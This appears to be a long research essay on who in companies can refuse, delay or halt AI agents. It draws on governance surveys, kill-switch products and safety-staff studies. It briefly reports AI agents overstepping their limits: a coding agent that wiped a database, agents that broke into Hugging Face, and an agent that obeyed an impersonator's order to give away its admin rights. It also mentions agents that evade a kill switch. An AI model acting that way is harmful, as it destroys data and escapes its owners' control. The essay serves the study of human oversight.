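In the IAPP's survey, about 80% of organisations had an AI governance employee at director level or above, compared with 41% in Frimpong and Botchey's newer survey. Company size probably explains much of the gap, since 71% of the IAPP's respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, while only 34% of the organisations in the newer survey were that large. A mid-sized retailer is more likely to resemble the second group, with a manager in charge of AI governance rather than a director or executive.

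### Who can refuse at six named companies

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* also describes AI governance at seven companies, based on information the companies provided. Cohere builds AI models and is mainly a provider. The other six are closer to the deployers discussed here, although IBM and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also build AI systems for clients. None of the descriptions makes clear who may refuse a use of AI, but some come close.

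Mastercard screens its AI projects through a risk assessment, and a council of senior leaders reviews any that might be high-risk. Together with the core AI governance team, the council "advises the different functions" on what they must do to reduce the risk. On that wording, even the council is at level 2, though a product team would probably find it hard to ignore advice from senior executives. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council, so one of its two leaders presumably also has an interest in seeing AI used.

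BCG starts earlier, by giving consultants a first assessment of a project's risks and the safeguards it will need before the project begins. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law then add further requirements, and a shared tool records whether the project team has met them. A council of senior executives reviews every high-risk project. The process appears to include authority to attach conditions, one of the four kinds of halt. It is less clear whether the council can end a project, because its stated role is to provide "review and guidance".

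At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that tries to break AI tools before the company releases them. The company hopes this will convince people that no tool goes out until it has been "proven safe", but the account doesn't identify who decides whether a tool meets that standard. IBM has an AI Ethics Board with decision-making power over ethics policies and practices, but it is unclear whether that power extends to individual products. The advisory firm Kroll has a working group on AI risk and strategy.

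Randstad comes closest to an answer. Its AI steering committee is responsible for "key decision-making around AI use" and looks specifically at cross-border uses. A separate data ethics board examines ethical problems on its own initiative or when the committee asks. With that responsibility, the committee can presumably reject a use, which would put it at level 3 or 4.

In most of these companies, specialists prepare the case and a group of senior people considers it. A company can therefore have authority over AI without giving any to its AI safety staff. An engineer at Randstad who wanted to stop an agent would probably have to persuade the steering committee, which leaves her at level 2 even if the committee is at level 4. She would still be better off than an engineer who could take her case only to the product manager, because the committee isn't judged on whether that product launches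 on time.

### Do security chiefs rank fourth?

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 96% of chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run corporate security, are responsible for AI governance and risk management. According to the security company Acuvity, CISOs rank only fourth among those who lead AI security. Together, these figures may suggest that companies make CISOs responsible for AI but give them little say over it.

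The figures come from different surveys of different people. According to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), the first figure is based on a survey of 650 CISOs in July and August 2025. The CISOs were describing their own jobs, and by "responsible" they may have meant anything from running AI governance to attending a committee.

The ranking comes from a survey of 275 security and business leaders, which Acuvity announced in October 2025 and which now appears in Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). Respondents chose one answer to the question "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" The question was not about who makes decisions, although one of the report's headings is "CIOs control decisions while CISOs rank fourth". Of the respondents, 29% chose the chief information officer or the IT organisation, 17.4% chose chief data officers,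 15% infrastructure and operations teams, 14.5% CISOs, and 12.3% technology chiefs or engineering. About 10% said that several groups shared the responsibility.

With 275 respondents, 15% is about 41 people and 14.5% is about 40, so the CISOs could have tied for third place if one person had answered differently. The two surveys are also compatible, since nearly every CISO could have some responsibility for AI while few have the main responsibility for securing it.

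The chief information officer's first place in the ranking is a more reliable result than the order below it, and it matters more for safety staff. That executive is usually responsible for getting new systems running, so a security engineer who wants to delay an agent may have to ask the person who promised to deliver it. Hopkins blames this kind of reporting line for warnings that are not acted on.

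Estimates of the security team's role depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. Security teams ranked first in the Stanford survey described earlier but well behind privacy and legal teams in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73% reported conflict within their companies over who owns the controls for AI security. HiddenLayer, Splunk and Proofpoint all sell security products and benefit when customers worry about such gaps, so their numbers deserve some caution. Still, if a company hasn't decided who owns the controls, it probably hasn't decided who may use them against a popular agent.

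### What to ask next

Across the surveys, companies usually place this work inside an existing department, several of its leaders have titles that suggest a higher rank than they hold, and many senior people can't say who is in charge. Advisers outnumber people with a veto in the one survey that counted both. Respondents in all of these surveys described an arrangement, but none were asked what happened when somebody tested it.

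A better survey would ask about the last time a member of the AI safety staff wanted to refuse, delay or withdraw an AI system. It would ask whether the system went ahead anyway, who made the final decision, how long that took, and whether the person who objected still had the same job a year later. Researchers should question the safety employee and the product manager separately, because they may remember the dispute differently.

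The answers would distinguish companies that look identical in the existing data. Suppose two insurers each launch 40 agents in a year, and both report that their head of AI safety can veto a launch. Frimpong and Botchey's survey would record "high" authority for both. At the first insurer, the head of AI safety refuses six launches, and the chief operating officer reverses five of those decisions within a week. At the second, the head of AI safety also refuses six, and all six teams fix the fault before they launch.

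A third insurer might report no refusals. Its product teams may know that the safety engineer will refuse a careless design and fix the problems before she sees them, or she may have learned that refusing is pointless. To tell these apart, the survey would also need to cover how many agents the teams changed because they expected her to object, and how many she approved despite thinking they were unsafe.

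## Who can stop an agent that is already running

Refusing to launch an agent takes only a decision, but stopping one that is already running also takes practical steps, and companies often leave the decision and the steps to different people.

### What stopping involves

An agent acts only through the programs that carry out its model's requests. These programs are ordinary software, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), so people can stop them in the ordinary ways, whatever the model outputs.

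Suppose the insurer's claims agent starts paying every claim twice. The smallest step is to end the session, meaning the agent's work on one claim. If the next claim starts a new session, someone also has to close the queue. A stronger step is to withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. The model may keep requesting payments, but the payment system will reject the requests. Any other program that uses the same key will also stop working.

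Disabling one tool is less disruptive than stopping the whole agent. Without its payment tool, the agent can still read files and prepare claims for a person to approve. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends graduated controls. A bank would first slow the agent down, then restrict it, then have a person check its work, and only then stop it completely. He warns that stopping an agent in the middle of payments or fraud checks can itself cause an incident.

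Once the agent stops, someone has to do its work. The insurer handles 5,000 small claims a week. If a claims handler can settle 40 a day, the insurer immediately needs 25 handlers, and it may have moved them to other jobs when the agent took over. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it.

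The last step is to undo the damage, which may be impossible. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a coding agent wiped the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react. Only a good backup, or permissions that keep the agent from deleting the database, can protect a company from such an accident.

The product a company buys also limits how precisely the company can stop an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. For 20 products, the documentation described a way to pause or stop the agent. For four, including products from IBM and HubSpot, it described none, even though the agents could run on their own. The researchers didn't test the products, so some may have an undocumented stop control.

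On some business platforms, the only ways to stop an agent were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which affects who has to make the decision. If stopping the claims agent also stops the agents that answer emails and book repairs, three departments will object, and the safety engineer will probably need support from someone senior to all of them.

MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the company is describing its own product.

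### Permission without access, and access without permission

The agent works around the clock and handles about 30 claims an hour, averaging 300 dollars each. If the double payments begin at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the insurer loses roughly 9,000 dollars an hour.

The operations engineer on call notices the problem and could revoke the agent's key in a minute, but nobody has told him he is allowed to. If he revokes it and has misread the data, he will have halted a weekend's claims by mistake, and the head of claims will want to know who gave him permission. He messages his manager and waits, and by 10 a.m. the insurer has lost about $70,000.

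Suppose the safety engineer notices first. She has level 4 authority over running agents, so only the chief executive or the board could reverse her decision, but she has no login for the payment system. When she calls the operations desk, either nobody answers or the person who answers has never heard of her, and the insurer loses the same amount.

These two problems need different solutions, and giving the safety engineer a grander title would solve neither. The operations engineer needs a written rule that allows him to stop the agent when he sees duplicate payments and protects him from punishment for a false alarm. The safety engineer needs a working login or a colleague who must act on her call.

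Sometimes nobody inside the company has the access needed to stop an agent. Duffus and May note that banks usually get their AI from other firms, so the vendor often holds the power to take a system offline, although the bank has to answer to its regulators. A named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless the contract grants it, and older software contracts typically don't. The insurer can at least revoke the keys to its own payment system. A bank that has outsourced its debt collection may have to ask the collection agency to stop the agent.

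Access without permission is also a security problem. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company therefore has to check who is giving a stop command, and should set up that check beforehand so that it doesn't delay the stop in an emergency.

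People with both permission and access may still hesitate. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used, and he died ten days later. An engineer who might halt thousands of payments by mistake has more reason to hesitate than those riders did.

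One remedy is to make stopping the default. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its emergency procedures, and Axios reports that its responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A bank could adopt the same rule for its own agents. The engineer on call would then have to justify letting an agent run, instead of having to prove that something was wrong before stopping it.

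### Which is missing more often

Perez, a law professor, tried to find out whether authority or technology was more often missing when AI did harm. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and excluded those in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but 506 cases lacked the legal or institutional authority it required and 126 lacked the technology.

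That suggests permission is scarcer than access, but the evidence has limitations. Two language models did the first round of coding, and their labels for whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60% of cases. Perez then resolved the differences. He also counts the authority of courts and regulators, so the 506 cases are not a count of safety staff without a mandate. One of his examples is an American algorithm that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, which no court or other body halted.

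For agents, technology was more often the missing element than authority. But Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, which can do harm before anything detects the danger. An insurer can cut off a claims agent by revoking a key. Office agents may therefore be more like the systems where authority was missing, though Perez's data are too broad to confirm this.

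Automatic cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the 241 times a system was stopped, while 76 came from private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product.

### What staff know about shutting AI down

Many people whose work involves checking or securing AI don't know how quickly their organisation could stop it. ISACA (2026), a professional association, asked more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. About 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Among those who gave a time, about four in five expected to halt it within an hour.

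A privacy specialist may not know that an operations engineer can cut off an agent in a minute, so a "don't know" answer does not mean that the organisation is unable to stop one. But other answers suggest that many organisations have not prepared. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly.

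Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the fault. At the error rate in the insurer's original test, the agent wrongly pays out about 180 dollars an hour, so an hour's delay hardly matters. An hour would have been too slow for the trading firm Knight Capital, which accidentally reactivated an old program in 2012 and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes.

When asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, the poll's respondents most often named the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). Another 20% did not know. The people accountable for the harm may not be the ones who can stop it, since a board, for example, won't be on call to revoke an agent's key if it starts making double payments overnight on a weekend.

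ISACA benefits when its members feel unprepared, because it sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk. It advertises them in the same press releases as the results.

### Do 72% of banks lack a kill switch?

The American Banker headline misrepresents the survey behind its much starker figure. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports answers from 230 US banking professionals to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?", which had four possible answers. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, for a total of 72%.

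About a third of the bankers surveyed considered kill switches their bank's weakest area of incident response, but the survey doesn't measure how many banks have one. Respondents had to name a weakest area even if their bank was well prepared, and someone at a bank with no kill switch might have chosen regulatory reporting instead. If everyone had answered at random, any two of the four answers would together have drawn about half of the respondents.

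Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and services to banks, encouraged the misreading by presenting the 34% in its press release as people saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Duffus and May, who both work there, more accurately describe the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

### Incidents, and agents that nobody has retired

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of organisations reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Reported effects included data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%). Token Security commissioned the survey and has an interest in a high number because it sells tools for managing the identities and access of software such as agents. "Incident" could also cover anything from a brief fault to a serious leak.

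It also found that only 21% of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. If an agent's keys still work after a company stops using the agent, someone could restart it by accident or an attacker could use the keys.

In the same survey, 82% had discovered "shadow" agents, which staff run without the organisation's knowledge or approval, although 68% were highly confident they could see what agents they had. A safety engineer can't stop an agent she doesn't know about, whatever her authority.

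### How often companies withdraw agents

Large companies seem to withdraw or roll back agents quite often. Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, commissioned a survey of 2,527 decision-makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees. According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), an independent panel supplied the respondents, who worked in ten countries and answered in January 2026.

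In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of organisations that had put an agent into use said they had shut down a live agent, or returned it to an earlier version, because of a "governance failure". About 31% gave a leak of personal data as the reason, 21% false output or a risk to the brand, 17% a lack of records to audit, and 6% something else. Another 23% said they had never done so, and 3% did not know.

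The 74% excludes companies that had not yet launched an agent. Only 62% of those surveyed had one in use, so if these are the companies Sinch counted, about 46% of the whole sample had withdrawn or rolled back an agent. A company could also answer yes whether it had restored last week's instructions after one bad answer or abandoned its agent for good. Sinch writes that companies "have been forced" to withdraw or roll back agents, but it did not mention force in the survey question.

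Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch mainly attributes this to better monitoring, which detects failures that other companies miss. *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (Sinch, 2026) offers some support for this explanation, reporting that 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. People closer to the agents apparently hear about more rollbacks, but they may also count small reversals that a marketing director would not call a rollback.

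Mature companies may simply run more agents. Because the question is whether a rollback has ever happened, each extra agent makes a yes more likely. Suppose every agent has a 30% chance of a rollback, independently of the other agents and of the company's guardrails. Then 76% of companies with four agents would have had at least one rollback, compared with 83% of companies with five, so one extra agent could account for the whole difference.

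Sinch found that financial firms with more mature guardrails were further along in deployment, and Deloitte's *Banking on trust* also links stronger AI governance in banks to broader use of AI. But financial firms as a group had a below-average rollback rate of 69%, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Another possibility is that governance did not prevent the failures. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) argues that if governance were the solution, the most mature teams would have fewer rollbacks. This is hard to reconcile with Sinch's other explanation, because if mature companies have more rollbacks because they notice more problems, the rollback rate is a poor measure of failure. The argument also suits Sinch commercially, since the report says that communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells, should provide many of the safety systems that customers' engineers now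 build themselves. It may still be partly right, since most companies with mature guardrails launched at least one agent that they later withdrew or rolled back. Nobody knows how many they would have had to withdraw without those guardrails.

The rollback could also have come first, contrary to what all three explanations assume. A company might have had an embarrassing rollback in 2024, improved its guardrails because of it, and described them as mature in 2026.

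Maturity is a matter of opinion here. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, compared with 18% of the directors and managers who build them. A gap of seven percentage points with so many possible explanations is weak evidence for any of them. To choose between them, researchers would need the number of rollbacks per agent and the harm each agent did before someone stopped it.

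### Who orders a withdrawal

Sinch published the reasons for the rollbacks but not who ordered them. Its respondents were all responsible for their company's AI communications strategy, so many of them probably owned the agent that failed. A product manager doesn't need a safety engineer's permission to withdraw his own agent, so the engineer may have had no part in the decision. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, only about a fifth of organisations gave their highest AI governance role a veto. The two samples differ, but together they suggest that line managers ordered many of the rollbacks. Although Sinch's figure is good evidence that companies stop agents, it gives very weak support to the claim that safety staff can make them do it.

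Individual cases would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to find one from 2025 or 2026 in which an ordinary company withdrew an agent and a named person made the decision. The closest match in Perez's article is from 2016, when a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing minor injuries, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The mall was an ordinary deployer, but Perez doesn't identify who made the decision.

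People other than the deployer can also stop an agent. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own agents, stopped a July 2026 intrusion without knowing that the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI. The team needed no authority over those agents because it was defending its own systems.

A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until 1 July. Any company running an agent on one of those models would have had to stop it or switch models, whatever its own safety staff thought. But providers and governments are unlikely to step in over an insurer's double payments, so the insurer still needs someone on its own staff who can stop the agent.

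An outage can show whether a company could cope without its agent. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding, ChatGPT for just over two hours and Claude for nearly three, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells business phone and internet services, so it has an interest in companies keeping people on the phones, but it is right to ask who answers customers when the AI stops.

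A company can find out who is able to stop an agent by switching it off for an hour on a quiet day. It would learn who has the password, whom that person feels obliged to call first, and whether anyone can take over the agent's work. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "isn't a control" if nobody has tested it in production.

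## Whether independence and a right to stop change what companies do

Companies that give their risk or safety staff more rank tend to lose less money and injure fewer people. Researchers found this pattern by comparing many companies in banking and construction. It only partly supports giving AI safety staff a right to stop, because the strongest studies measured pay, seniority and the board's attention, and did not record how often anyone refused anything. Well-run companies may also be more likely to promote their safety staff, so the promotions may not have caused the good results.

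### Risk managers in the financial crisis

The most careful evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), which examines whether banks with strong and independent risk management did better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. It covers 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Its main alternative hypothesis is that banks appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" and leave the real power with traders and executives, which is very close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

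For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers collected six facts about each bank, mostly from its public filings. Four were about the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average committee. The researchers used a statistical method to combine the six into a single index, so they did not have to decide which mattered most.

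Having a chief risk officer (CRO) soon stopped distinguishing one bank from another. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, the year of the crash. Even in 2009, the CRO was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

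The researchers then compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13% lower the following year. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on a very bad day, and a 13% reduction would make that about 4.1%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but such a bank would still have done very badly in 2008.

It is less clear how the stronger risk managers achieved this. Banks with a higher index held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the fact that the very largest banks held disproportionately many. So the study gives good reason to think that banks with strong risk functions did better, but little direct evidence that their risk managers achieved this by blocking risky investments.

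### Did the risk managers cause the better results?

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its chief risk officer well, without the officer changing any decision. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. If banks set their controls by learning from losses, the worst-hit banks should have improved the most, so their behaviour looks more like a fixed attitude to risk.

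Comparing a bank with itself over time accounts for attitudes that never change, but not for a new chief executive who dislikes risk and, in the same year, promotes the CRO and sells the riskiest assets. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this by using the fact that many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian crisis and a change in US banking law. For each bank, they looked at how much *other* banks of a similar size had done so. A bank may well follow its peers, but its peers' decisions in 1999 should not directly affect its own losses in 2008. When they used only the part of a bank's index that its peers' behaviour could predict, they got similar results.

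This method works only if the peers' behaviour has no other connection with the bank's losses. That assumption is open to doubt, because banks of a similar size often have similar customers and the same supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain all of their findings. They think both explanations are partly true, which seems about right. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, points to the same difficulty, because the limited evidence suggests that a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk function is.

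The bias could also run the other way. Banks with large derivatives trading operations tended to have a higher index, presumably because they had more risk to manage. If riskier banks hire stronger risk managers, a simple comparison will make those managers look less useful than they are.

### The CRO's pay and the board's attention

A company considering promoting its head of AI safety would want to know which of the six ingredients mattered. Ellul and Yerramilli examined the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately. They found that lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns in the crisis were linked mainly to the board's oversight, while higher profits were linked mainly to the CRO's pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither ingredient on its own had a statistically significant link with tail risk.

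A powerful chief risk officer may therefore achieve little if the board's risk committee rarely meets or doesn't understand the subject. In about 69% of the yearly observations of banks, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in finance. A retailer's board is unlikely to be better prepared for a dispute about an AI agent.

Ellul and Yerramilli's index leaves out the reporting line, the part of the structure Hopkins cares about most. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested it on up to 372 US banks. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had higher share returns during the crisis. This agrees with Ellul and Yerramilli, but the evidence is not fully separate, because both studies cover US banks in the same crisis. A board that insists on hearing from the CRO directly may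 also be unusually attentive in other ways.

Some people in the industry thought at the time that reporting lines mattered much less than this. *Reporting for duty*, a trade-press article from the crisis, noted that Goldman Sachs had written down only 3 billion dollars on subprime mortgages, far less than most of its peers, although its chief risk officer reported to the chief financial officer. One person it quoted argued that a chief risk officer's place in the hierarchy matters more than the reporting line, provided that top management listens. Goldman is a fair counterexample to the idea that a direct line is necessary, but it is only one bank, and a direct line could still help on average.

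A bank that puts its AI agents under the CRO can apply these findings to its most senior roles with some confidence. They are a much poorer guide to whether each release should need the signature of the engineer who tests the agents. She may be five levels below the CRO, and neither study measured the powers of people at her level. A strong CRO might give her someone better to escalate to.

Share prices and bad loans also measure harm to the bank, so neither study can show whether a strong CRO protects customers when harming them is profitable.

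### What 58 articles on safety staff found

Workplace safety research has the advantage of counting injuries to people. *The Value Proposition for the Occupational Health and Safety Professional* (Borys, 2014) reviewed 58 articles for INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organisations. The network had an interest in finding that safety practitioners are worth employing, but Borys classed 34 of the articles as weak evidence or expert opinion.

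He rated only two studies as strong, for looking directly at safety staff rather than for their design. The two he considered best designed were older work by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which Cohen summarised in 1977, and a Dutch study that Hale and colleagues published in 2010.

The NIOSH researchers began with 42 pairs of companies matched by industry, size and region. In each pair, one company had far more accidents than the other. The matching removes many other explanations for the difference in accident rates. Eight factors distinguished the safer companies. One was safety training for workers, which included lectures by the safety specialist. The specialist's rank was not one of the eight. When the researchers visited seven of the pairs to check their results, the specialist's role was not among the factors they found.

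Rank appeared only in the third stage, when the researchers studied five plants with the lowest rates of lost-time injury in the country. In four of them, the safety director had daily contact with the plant manager. Safety staff also approved proposed changes to workplace design and production procedures, which seems close to level 3. This stage included no dangerous plants for comparison, and safety directors in plants with many accidents may also have seen the plant manager every day.

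Hale and colleagues followed 17 safety projects at 29 Dutch companies and compared conditions before and after. The successful projects had the backing of an energetic top manager or, above all, an energetic safety coordinator. Companies without such a person were five times as likely to fail to carry out their plans. This supports the people who believe in persuasion, since success depended on the coordinator's drive and creativity. But the companies had already decided to try these projects. A coordinator who is good at getting a new training scheme adopted might still be unable to stop a popular agent.

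### Accident rates where safety staff had authority

The figure most favorable to giving safety staff authority comes from one of the two studies that Borys rated strong. Cameron, Hare and Duff surveyed 101 British construction companies, which employed 660 safety staff. The accident rate was 60% lower where safety staff had management authority than where they only gave advice.

The 60% fall in accidents is not a reliable guide to what would happen if a company gave an adviser a veto. The study defined authority by a person's place in the organisation, including whom they reported to, and did not specify what the authority to give orders consisted of. Everyone with full authority was a senior manager who had rank, access to the top and the right to give orders, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

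The same study found a 60% lower accident rate in two other comparisons. Companies with their own safety staff did better than those that used only outside consultants, and companies whose safety staff vetted subcontractors did better than those whose staff did not. If the three effects were separate and multiplied, a company with all three would have about 6% of the accidents of a company with none (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), which is hard to believe. More likely, the three comparisons partly reflect the same well-run companies. The researchers acknowledged that they had not accounted for safety culture.

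Rebbitt's study, the other one that Borys rated strong, compared the number of safety professionals with construction deaths in the United States, Britain and Canada. Having more professionals was associated with fewer deaths, but having more safety "practitioners", who lacked the education and training that certification requires, was not. The study covers numbers and qualifications, so it doesn't show whether any of these people should have a veto.

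Giving safety staff smaller powers may help too. Abudayyeh and colleagues surveyed large US construction companies and found fewer injuries and illnesses where the safety manager could spend more than 1,000 dollars on improvements. The insurer could easily copy this by letting its safety engineer order another batch of tests without asking the product manager to pay for it. She would then be less likely to lose an argument because she had no money to test her claim.

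Some studies found no benefit. In 62 US hospitals, the presence of a safety professional had no effect on injury rates. A British study found that companies with more competent safety advice had worse safety records. Its researchers suspected that dangerous industries hire better-qualified advisers, but they had too few companies to check. Similarly, banks with big trading operations tend to have stronger risk functions.

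Borys contradicts himself on reporting lines. He first lists authority exercised through a line to senior management as having strong support, apparently because of the British construction study. Later he writes that there is no strong evidence that the reporting line matters, and he recommends more research on it. His later conclusion is safer. The idea recurs in the literature, including in a study of 12 coal mines that had won safety awards, where the safety officer reported directly to the mine manager. But because that study covered only award winners, it can't show that other mines did anything different.

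Reporting directly to senior management may also be stressful. Minnick surveyed 442 American safety professionals and found that those who reported through a "line of power", for example to a chief executive, had more role stress than those who reported to a specialist department. Borys suggests that some stress may come with being close to important decisions.

These findings carry over to AI agents unevenly. A veto might be worth more to AI safety staff, because blocking a faulty agent prevents every mistake it would have made, while stopping a dangerous job on a building site affects one crew on one afternoon. But construction companies know from long experience which jobs kill people, whereas an AI safety engineer may have to decide whether to use her veto from eight bad payments in a test.

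### Nine companies in mining and energy

Savitha Balu tested Hopkins's argument about decentralised companies more directly in *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*. Balu asked 30 safety professionals at nine Australian resource companies how much influence they had.

Balu found that four factors shaped a safety professional's influence: the company's structure, its leaders' support, its management systems and the professional's own credibility. The first factor supports Hopkins's view that structure matters. But if the other three also matter, two companies with the same organisation chart could give their safety staff very different amounts of influence.

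Two hypothetical insurers show how the factors might trade off. At the first, the AI safety engineer reports to a head of safety who reports to the chief executive, which is the structure Hopkins would recommend. But the chief executive finds the subject boring, and no procedure requires product teams to tell the engineer about new tools. At the second, the engineer reports to the head of claims, whose department owns the agent. The head of claims respects her because she once caught an expensive error, and the release system won't accept a new tool without her comments.

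The engineer would probably change more decisions at the second insurer this year. But if the head of claims leaves, the next engineer may have an unsympathetic boss who also sets her pay, while at the first insurer a new chief executive could suddenly make the structure useful. The release system would still work in either case. Management systems and structure therefore seem more worth building for a company that expects its managers to move on. Credibility is the only one of the four that the engineer can work on by herself.

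The study measured perceived influence. A person may feel influential because managers are polite, or feel ignored although a manager quietly took the advice. The study covered 30 people at nine companies, only three or four from each, so it would be hard to tell a company with a bad structure from one with an unpersuasive safety manager. I would not rank the four factors on this evidence. It is more useful as a warning that changing the organisation chart may not be enough.

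### Whether people use a right to stop

Many industrial companies give people "stop-work authority", a right to halt a job they consider unsafe. Zohar, whose 1980 study of Israeli organisations began the research on safety climate, thought the power to stop production or remove workers from the production hall indicated a safety officer's status. But stop-work authority will not prevent many accidents if people are afraid to use it.

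For their preprint *Gatekeepers Under Pressure*, Ayres, May and colleagues asked people whose work involves such refusals what happens to them. They surveyed 335 engineering professionals in 22 countries in January and February 2026 and compared three groups. Health and safety staff can withdraw work permits and stop unsafe jobs. Quality engineers check finished work against a standard and can refuse to pass it. Commissioning engineers test a new plant or system before its owner takes it over.

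Of the health and safety staff, 63% often met pushback when they raised a concern, compared with 28% of the quality engineers. About 58% often saw risk assessments rushed or done superficially, compared with 6% of the quality engineers, and 32% often felt pressure to accept more risk than they thought right, compared with none of the quality engineers. One safety professional wrote that "the anger by construction crews outweighs my job role" and was looking for a less pressured job. Although 84% of the health and safety staff were satisfied with their work, only 37% clearly intended to stay with their employer.

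The percentages are less reliable than they look. The survey included 81 commissioning engineers but only 19 health and safety staff and 20 quality engineers, so 63% of the health and safety staff is 12 people. Ayres and colleagues call their results for the two small groups preliminary. They also compared the groups on seven questions about pressure, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. With the usual strict correction for this, only the difference in rushed risk assessments would remain significant.

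The researchers did not ask how often anyone had stopped work. The nearest thing in the survey is a question about hesitating to challenge others, and the answers are surprising:

| Group | Found communication open | Hesitated to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning engineers (81) | 16% | 17% |
| Health and safety staff (19) | 37% | 32% |
| Quality engineers (20) | 45% | 40% |

Quality engineers had the friendliest workplaces and were the most hesitant to reject work. Ayres and colleagues suggest that these engineers spend a long time in the same project team and come to like their colleagues, which makes it unpleasant to fail their work. Commissioning engineers may have come to see refusal as the main purpose of their job. Neither explanation comes from a direct test, and the two groups probably also differ in age, seniority and much else. Still, it seems plausible that people find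 it harder to reject the work of colleagues they like.

This is awkward for AI safety staff, because closeness to the people they oversaw helped the health physicists in Huising's study. A company could keep its safety engineer in the product team but let a colleague outside the team make the final decision on her findings. That colleague would lack some of her knowledge of the agent, and the arrangement helps only if she writes down her findings without softening them.

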